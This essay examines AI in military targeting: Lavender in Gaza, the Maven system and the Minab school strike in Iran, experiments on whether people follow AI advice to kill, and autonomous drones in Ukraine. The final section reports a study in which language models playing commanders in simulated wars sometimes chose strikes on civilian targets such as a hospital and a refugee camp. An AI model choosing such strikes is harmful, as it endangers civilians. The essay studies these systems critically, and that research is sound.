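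The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. It often bombed these men at home. Such a limit is separate from the threshold, because it sets how many bystanders may die once the army has chosen a target. It can matter far more than the accuracy of the list. If, to invent an example, an army struck 100 men on a list that was 90 per cent correct, and each strike killed five bystanders, it would hit 10 men listed by mistake and kill 500 bystanders.

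| Invented case | Strikes | Civilians struck by mistake | Bystanders killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 90% correct, five bystanders per strike | 100 | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| List 100% correct, five bystanders per strike | 90 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| List 90% correct, one bystander per strike | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

A perfect list would save 60 people. A stricter limit on bystander deaths, with the same flawed list, would save 400.

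The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met legal requirements. The disagreement about what Lavender is may be partly about wording, since software can cross-reference records and score people by the result. But the military's account of independent examination also conflicts with reports of 20-second glances, and outsiders have no review records to show which is accurate.

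*What is Human in Judgment?* concludes in a footnote, based on a Washington Post report from December 2024, that the early claim about operators having only seconds was probably incorrect. It favours a later interpretation, that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

Part of the original article supports this. The officers told +972 that the number of people on the list kept changing as their superiors moved the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, which agrees with the officers' account of the limit on bystanders.

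If commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, a reviewer with an hour for each name would probably have approved most of the same people as a reviewer with 20 seconds. The slower reviewer could have made a difference only if he had other evidence and was allowed to insist on it. Speed may still have mattered, because an officer with more time might find out that a phone had changed hands. But it cannot be the whole explanation, and a longer review under the same orders would not have changed the limit on bystander deaths.

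### The pace of the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System to choose targets and weapons, and the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House said in April that the US military had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

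Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an exceedingly short time to confirm that targets were legitimate. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They may be right, but the pace of strikes alone does not show how long each review took. One team checking 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before the war would have had less than three minutes for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have had almost an hour. The military has not said how many people checked the targets, and much of the work on fixed sites had been done years earlier.

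That earlier work had its own dangers, because a target list can be out of date.

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards navy base and had once been part of it. By 2016, a fence separated the two, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

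On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the first findings of the military's inquiry. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the missiles' coordinates using an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency label that identified the building as military. Many people had immediately blamed AI, and investigators had considered whether it was at fault, but officials said that human error was more likely.

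Albergotti's sources also thought the compound had probably been on a list that the military had compiled over decades. The military had software that could compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but reviewers normally asked for that check only if they had already noticed something odd. An AI system that searched the internet might have saved the school, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

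Later reports gave a larger role to software and to people who ignored its warnings. An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and left a note in a system that did not share data with the one the planners used, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did it for "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is correct, the commanders removed friction that the software had added.

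In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline mentions only AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

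This would be automation bias even if Maven gave no wrong answer, because staff would have believed it was making a check that nobody had assigned to it. This account is compatible with Cohen's, since the commanders who dismissed alerts from one program may not be the people who waited for alerts from another.

EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Maven may itself have identified the building as a target, or it may only have moved an old database entry to the top of a list. The second explanation fits the other reports better, because the false label was years old. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

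The military has given outsiders little information to settle the matter. An independent officer submitted a first report to Central Command in April. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed damage assessment that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen. In a letter later that month, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an analyst's warning. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

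On this evidence, AI did not create the error that killed the children of Minab. It may have made the error harder to catch by speeding up the work and giving staff a false sense that something was checking the data. How much difference this made is unknown. The New York Times compares the strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based on old maps. That mistake did not require AI. Larry Lewis, who had earlier compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing practice can speed up such errors.

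Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could compare every listed site with a recent image, a check that human reviewers had made only when something looked suspicious. This would slow some attacks, unless hurried commanders bypassed the software's warnings too.

### Why the machines' accuracy remains unknown

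Governments often announce how many targets they have struck, and rules of engagement tend to leak because thousands of people have to follow them. Accuracy is much harder to measure because investigators would need to know which targets the software proposed, which proposals people rejected, and who was actually at each location.

All three campaigns lack most of this. In Somalia nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. In Gaza the only published error rate comes from anonymous officers describing their own army's check. In Iran one terrible mistake, the strike on a school, is well documented, but the error rate is unknown because no one has independently examined the rest of the 13,000 targets. Klare notes that journalists found other civilian buildings destroyed in strikes that the White House had described as entirely lawful.

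Assessing targeting software requires records of the proposals that reviewers rejected as well as those they approved, because casualty counts alone cannot separate the software's accuracy from the reviewers' care. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 30 of them civilian, and reviewers reject 25 of those 30. The force then attacks 75 targets, of which five, or about 7 per cent, are civilian, although 30 per cent of the software's proposals were wrong. Software that was wrong only 7 per cent of the time would produce almost the same casualty record if reviewers approved every proposal.

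The Pentagon may already have some of the missing data, because Maven can follow a target from first detection to strike in a single system. Its logs could show what the software proposed, how long each person looked at it and what they changed. Investigators would still have to find out who died. The Pentagon has published no such logs from Somalia, Syria or Iran.

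## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice to kill, 2022 to 2026

Experiments can record what advice a machine gave, whether it was right, and what the person did next, which armies have not published. Since 2022, several teams have asked students, cadets and soldiers to identify targets or approve strikes with the help of an AI adviser. Their results seem to conflict. Californian students usually gave in when a robot disagreed with them, West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice, and Israeli soldiers distrusted AI. The results differ partly because of how the researchers counted and partly because of whether people could check the advice.

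### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play the operator of an armed drone visiting 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

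The robot's opinion was random. It disagreed with the participant half of the time, whether or not the participant was right. The participants did not know this, though the robot told them it could make mistakes. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

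| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized android in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen, and people still changed 65 per cent of the answers that a plain box disputed in text.

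UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement, reports that accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, but those figures cover only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people almost always kept their first answer, so accuracy across all trials fell by about half as much, roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

The online figure of 41 per cent is worse than guessing, even though the advice was random, because participants' initial answers were better than guessing. They were right about 65 per cent of the time, and whenever the robot disagreed with a right answer, the robot was wrong. Anyone who gave in to every disagreement would therefore have been right in only about 35 per cent of those cases.

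Participants who had first said "enemy" were more likely to change their minds than those who had first said "civilian", so advice to spare people was more persuasive than advice to kill them. In the statistical models, starting from "enemy" raised the odds of a changed answer by about 60 per cent in both experiments, and more than doubled the odds of a changed decision about the missile. The robot made participants worse at telling enemies from civilians, but on balance it probably left them slightly less ready to fire.

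Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants could have inferred that a robot that disagreed half of the time was faulty. That would have been hard, because two competent observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would disagree in about 40 per cent of trials, or about five in 12 instead of six. Nobody told the participants whether their answers had been right, and those who took part online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

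Deferring to a better observer is sensible. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, it would have been right in almost four out of five disagreements with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was accurate, and the experiment gave them almost no way to find out that it wasn't.

When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no information. A reviewer who becomes more confident in this way may see less reason to check again.

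### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their drone task, which tested memory, does not resemble real military procedure. Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to the work of an air-defence crew in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

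In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This overconfidence among beginners is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. They measured people's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about their familiarity with AI and experience of using it. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. When measured against familiarity alone, the chance rose from 19 to 29 per cent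 and then fell to 22.

This curve measures how much people relied on the adviser, not how often it misled them. Someone who corrected a mistake after good advice counts as switching, as does someone who abandoned a right answer. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used the advice better, and their accuracy in using it rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

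The top of the curve is also uncertain because only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. The factors in the models explained very little of the variation in who switched.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see which answer was right.

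| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The raw figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted estimates are about twice as high because they come only from rounds in which the advice was wrong (870 rounds), and about half of all the advice was wrong. The statistical model also allowed for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge of and trust in AI, but this made little further difference.

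In both groups, the figures for rejecting right advice probably reflect mostly agreement with the AI. The study counted people as rejecting right advice if they did not change their answer after receiving it, and the number of rounds suggests that this included people who had been right from the start. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 520 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number in the analysis. A cadet who recognised a friendly aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept his answer would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

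*What is Human in Judgment?* concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures cannot establish that because, as the paper acknowledges, people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. Its historical example of aversion, the Vincennes, does not support the conclusion either, because the ship's computer never identified the airliner as civilian.

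The figures for following wrong advice have a similar problem, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If people did as well in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice that contradicted a right answer persuaded the cadets about one time in ten and the civilians about one time in three. These rough estimates are easier to compare with the drone experiments, where people gave in after about 60 per cent of all disagreements. The cadets' advantage over the civilians is also larger in these estimates than in the published figures.

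It is much less clear that military training produced this advantage. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is true, but the experiment measured how people treat advice, and three years of watching chatbots make confident mistakes could have changed that. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI to the three-year gap.

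The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. The cadets had volunteered for a little course credit, and they were much better at the task. In the adjusted model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that West Point's teaching about AI made the difference. Another possible explanation is that the cadets tried harder.

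### Soldiers who ignored or distrusted the machine

Two other experiments on military personnel found little sign of automation bias. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment on trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In short films, a person came into view and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

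The labels had no statistically significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

The researchers estimate that, in clear films with wrong labels, the trainees made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the person held a camera. This means the trainees shot about two in three people with cameras, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees seem to have paid little attention to them.

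The sample was too small to rule out a real effect, though. In the blurred films, participants made the right decision about a person with a rifle an estimated 87 per cent of the time with a wrong label and 70 per cent of the time with no label, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. A reader explains in a comment below the post that the experiments compared AI with human analysts. Preferring the human is an error only if the machine is the better judge, so some of this aversion may have been reasonable caution.

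The same reader reports that participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If so, anger can lower the threshold for approving a strike even among people who are looking at a screen and in no danger.

These results seem to conflict with reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each name on an AI-generated list in Gaza. But the participants knew that researchers were studying them, and they did not face a wartime commander's orders or demand for targets. People who distrust a machine in an experiment may still approve its proposals when their superiors expect them to.

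### Evidence, time and training

The experiments differed in what people could check, how long they had and who they were.

| Participants | Could they check the advice? | Time for the first answer | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and online adults (Holbrook and colleagues) | No, the marked photograph had gone | No limit | Gave in to 58–67% of disagreements |
| Young civilians (Horowitz and Kahn) | Yes, in the easier rounds | 10 seconds at most | Gave up a right answer perhaps one time in three |
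| West Point cadets (*What is Human in Judgment?*) | Yes, in the easier rounds | 10 seconds at most | Gave up a right answer perhaps one time in ten |
| Australian trainees (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | Yes, though less easily in the blurred films | Length of a short film | No detectable effect of labels |

People's ability to check the advice explains this pattern best. They deferred most when they had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, and they heeded the machine least when they could watch the scene themselves. Time pressure cannot be the main explanation, because the people who deferred most could take as long as they liked.

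Time probably matters when there is something to examine. In the nine-country survey, people switched 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds both allowed less time and obscured the aircraft more, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

The effect of training is harder to assess because the least trained people also had the least evidence. Only the West Point study gave people with and without military training the same task, and three years separated the two groups. Giving Holbrook's task to cadets would be a cleaner test. If they also gave in to a robot whose advice was random, their good results with aircraft would be due more to the evidence they had than to their training.

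A real reviewer who can replay the video resembles the West Point cadets, while one who receives only a name and a score resembles Holbrook's students. The Patriot crew also resembled the students, because they had little besides their computer's classification of a British jet.

### Advice about how many people may die

How many bystander deaths are acceptable in an attack is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative AI.

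In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions. To build such cases for *Split-Second Decisions*, a related study of time pressure, researchers had five officers rate 128 situations that varied in the importance of the target, the likely number of civilian casualties and the danger to allied troops. Because the right answer in these cases is disputable, the experiments can show that advice changes a person's threshold for attacking, but not that it makes their decisions worse.

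The US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) knew their adviser far better. For three months, 41 cadets worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human adviser in a simulated command post. They then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing every soldier, which would save all the civilians but kill 6 million people in total, to sacrificing every civilian, which would kill 4 million.

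The adviser first recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as with a human one (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense, and 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

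Several cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals, but as a group they followed the robot about as often as others followed a human. What people say about machines may be a poor guide to how they respond to advice. *Beyond Killer Robots* found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use of military AI in all nine countries surveyed, but this does not show whether the same people would overrule a machine that had picked a target.

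The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers kept asking. The advice to protect civilians also always came last, which may have given it an advantage. But a dissertation by Wolff found a similar pattern outside the military. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, while advice to maximise the number saved had little effect. AI advice was about as influential as human advice. Along with Holbrook's finding that people changed more readily from "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, this suggests that cautious advice from AI could increase restraint.

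### Feeling less responsible

Salatino and colleagues also found that the cadets reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when they worked with either AI. The conservative AI had this effect as well as the aggressive one, so feeling less responsible does not necessarily mean killing more people.

The researchers also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. This implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations, even though the cadets reported less responsibility when they had AI support. People may say that the machine shares the blame without feeling less in control of their actions.

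Military life may weaken the sense of agency even without AI. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* used a common indirect measure, asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result. People who feel in control tend to judge the interval as shorter. Junior cadets gave long estimates even when they could choose freely, whereas civilians did so mainly when following orders. A soldier who hands part of a decision to a machine may therefore already feel less in control of the decision than a civilian would.

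### Cheating through a machine

The clearest evidence that people use machines to do what they would avoid doing themselves comes from experiments on dishonesty. Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. People cheated significantly more often when they could delegate the act to AI. They were most willing to cheat when they could give the machine a goal without saying how to reach it.

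An officer who asks targeting software for as many targets as possible is in a somewhat similar position, because he never has to say that weak evidence is enough. But unlike a cheat, who knows he is breaking a rule, the officer may sincerely believe that a strike is lawful. The experiments also tested people who gave a machine instructions, not people who reviewed its advice.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided money with a stranger and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Generous people were more likely to use the AI, so the lower giving probably wasn't caused by selfish people choosing it. The researchers think that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so gain more from sharing the blame. If killing works in a similar way, the soldiers with the strongest scruples would have the most to gain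 from a machine that shared the decision, but an experiment about money doesn't show that they would use it that way.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, the researchers call for interfaces that give users less room to blame the machine and prompt them to think about what their instructions will lead to. They had not tested such interfaces.

### Ways to make people check

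These experiments already included some simple safeguards. Holbrook's robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and both his experiments and Horowitz and Kahn's made people commit to an answer before receiving advice. These safeguards may have helped a little, but neither team included a comparison group without them, and most of Holbrook's participants still gave in when the robot disagreed.

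Information about testing had a clearer effect on the West Point cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Comparable civilians barely responded. The cadets' response would be sensible in a real unit, but it did not help them in the experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random and the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. A reassuring test report can therefore mislead careful users if field conditions differ from test conditions.

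Explanations are the only remedy that researchers have tested on soldiers using a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led soldiers to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. According to the reader who commented on Schneier's post, the explanations showed three pieces of the data behind each recommendation, which gives a reviewer something to check. But lower aversion is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify the extra trust. If its list of targets is poor, lower aversion could lead to more wrongful strikes.

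*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Other designs make people think before they see the AI's advice, or show the advice only if they ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced excessive trust in AI when people planned healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying them on life-or-death decisions. The measures would probably help most where a reviewer has independent evidence to consider, since Holbrook's participants had unlimited time for their first answer and still deferred to the AI.

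People also check a machine's advice less when it is usually right. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. With software that was right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer might approve 19 sound proposals for every mistaken one they saw. The West Point cadets' success with much less accurate advice does not show that they would catch such rare mistakes.

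## Weapons and AI models that choose targets themselves, 2020 to 2026

When a person reviews a machine's proposed targets, it is hard to tell the machine's mistakes from the reviewer's. An autonomous weapon has no reviewer, so if its software mistakes a tractor for a tank, it attacks the tractor. Such weapons should be the clearest test of whether machines discriminate better than people, but armies have rarely used them and have published almost nothing about the weapons' mistakes.

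The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that in 2020 government forces had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target, or that anyone had died as a result. The manufacturer's chief executive said the Kargu could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

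### Drones that finish an attack and drones that search

Most of the later evidence comes from Ukraine, where radio jamming gives both armies a strong reason to want autonomy. A piloted drone that loses its link usually crashes or misses. With the simplest remedy, the pilot finds a target on video and locks the software onto it, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target, so this is not a fully autonomous weapon. But once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a targeted soldier tries to surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted truck.

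A more ambitious design also removes the pilot's choice of target. Someone sets an area and launches the drone, which searches there for objects its software is trained to recognise and attacks those it finds.

McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. A Ukrainian quoted by Radio Svoboda in October 2026 was delighted that the recognition software could spot a target a kilometre away and put a square around it before the pilot had noticed anything.

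The published success rates mostly measure how reliably drones reach their targets. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that self-guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates "as high as 95%" for interceptor drones with AI assistance. Interceptors chase other drones, so even a 100 per cent success rate would not show that the software can distinguish combatants from civilians.

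Better guidance can also increase the number of wrong strikes without making anyone's judgement worse. Suppose pilots lock onto the wrong target five times in 100. If 15 of every 100 drones reach their targets, fewer than one strike will be a mistake on average. If 75 reach their targets, almost four will be. The proportion of mistakes is the same, but far more of the pilots' decisions end in a strike.

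No public figure for either army's drones appears to separate fighters from civilians. Other countries may not be able to produce such a figure either. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for planning autonomous targeting while failing to record civilian harm.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two attacks in Ukraine come closest to showing a machine deciding alone. In 2024, according to the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainians launched ten small drones toward Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video or radio link. "Everything it sees will be killed", he told New Scientist. He said operators later flew piloted drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, notes that his statements are the only evidence that such weapons have killed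 soldiers. It adds that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones hardly had to discriminate. The planners had already decided that anyone in that field was an enemy, and no one has reported that they were wrong. But a test with no civilians present cannot produce a false alarm, so it cannot measure sensitivity. The drones also had no way to spare a lawful target, so they would have killed the Russian soldier who surrendered to a piloted drone near Bakhmut in 2023.

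In the second case, a small Russian winged drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It flew toward the propane tanks at a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The victims were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Yildirim (2026) reports the attack in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, drawing on an investigation by The New York Times.

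Russian operators had first pointed the drone in the right direction, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that AI made the final choice of target. The investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software on board, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Engineers could perhaps work out from such code which kinds of object the drone looked for, but they would still have to test it on many scenes to find out how often it was wrong.

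The Zaporizhzhia deaths are weak evidence about machine recognition, though, because the software does not seem to have mistaken the three victims for soldiers. The drone was heading for the propane tanks, which the software may have recognised correctly, but it hit a wall, as a piloted drone might have. People made the more important decision, which was to send an explosive drone toward a petrol station in a city. A pilot watching the video might have seen the victims and turned away, but Russian pilots in Kherson had often seen civilians clearly and attacked them.

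### Why a tank is easier to recognise than a surrender

Recognition software compares new images with pictures that people have labelled. This method suits tanks because they are large, hot and distinctively shaped, and armies have thousands of pictures of them from every angle. Identifying a target as a tank also settles most of the question of whether it is lawful to attack, because civilians do not drive tanks.

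Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some of the other's, so a drone that recognises a T-72 may be unable to identify which side is using it. In practice, someone sets the search area beyond the front line and assumes that every tank inside it is hostile.

A soldier may surrender by raising his hands, waving a shirt, lying down, dropping his rifle or walking toward the enemy. Each of these movements can also mean something else, and often only what he does in the next few seconds shows his intent. Wounded men may be unable to signal at all. AI models also have few pictures of surrender to learn from. If soldiers discovered that drones spared anyone with raised hands, some would raise their hands and keep fighting, even though the law forbids faking a surrender to attack.

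The rarity of surrender makes the problem worse. Suppose drones encounter 1,000 enemy soldiers, ten of whom are surrendering. The software recognises nine of the ten and mistakes only 5 per cent of the others for surrendering soldiers, which is excellent by laboratory standards.

| Invented case | Surrendering soldiers spared | Surrendering soldiers attacked | Fighting soldiers spared by mistake |
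|---|---|---|---|
| Software spares readily | 9 of 10 | 1 | About 50 of 990 |
| Same software, stronger evidence of surrender required | About 6 of 10 | About 4 | About 5 of 990 |

In the first case, five out of every six soldiers whom the drones spare are still fighting. A commander who had lost men to some of them would want the drones to spare soldiers only on stronger evidence of surrender. If the software were no better at telling surrendering soldiers from fighting ones, that change would cut the number of fighting soldiers spared by nine-tenths, but the drones would then attack about four of the ten soldiers trying to surrender.

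A human pilot faces the same trade-off and may handle it no better. But he can gather more evidence, as the Ukrainians near Bakhmut did when they dropped a message and watched whether the man followed their drone. An autonomous drone could in principle do the same if it carried a message and had enough battery to wait, but one that attacks by crashing into its target has little time to do so.

### Language models and civilian targets

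Language models can be put in the position of a commander, choosing what to attack and explaining why, whereas drones with recognition software can only find targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested three language models in 90 simulated air wars. In each, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Every country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armies, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

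| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | About a sixth | 14.77 |

Each simulation involved 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns, so even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Picking at random would have produced 42 such strikes per simulation, so the models were evidently avoiding civilian targets, but not reliably. The only statistically significant difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge because some attacks on power stations and railways are lawful and others are not.

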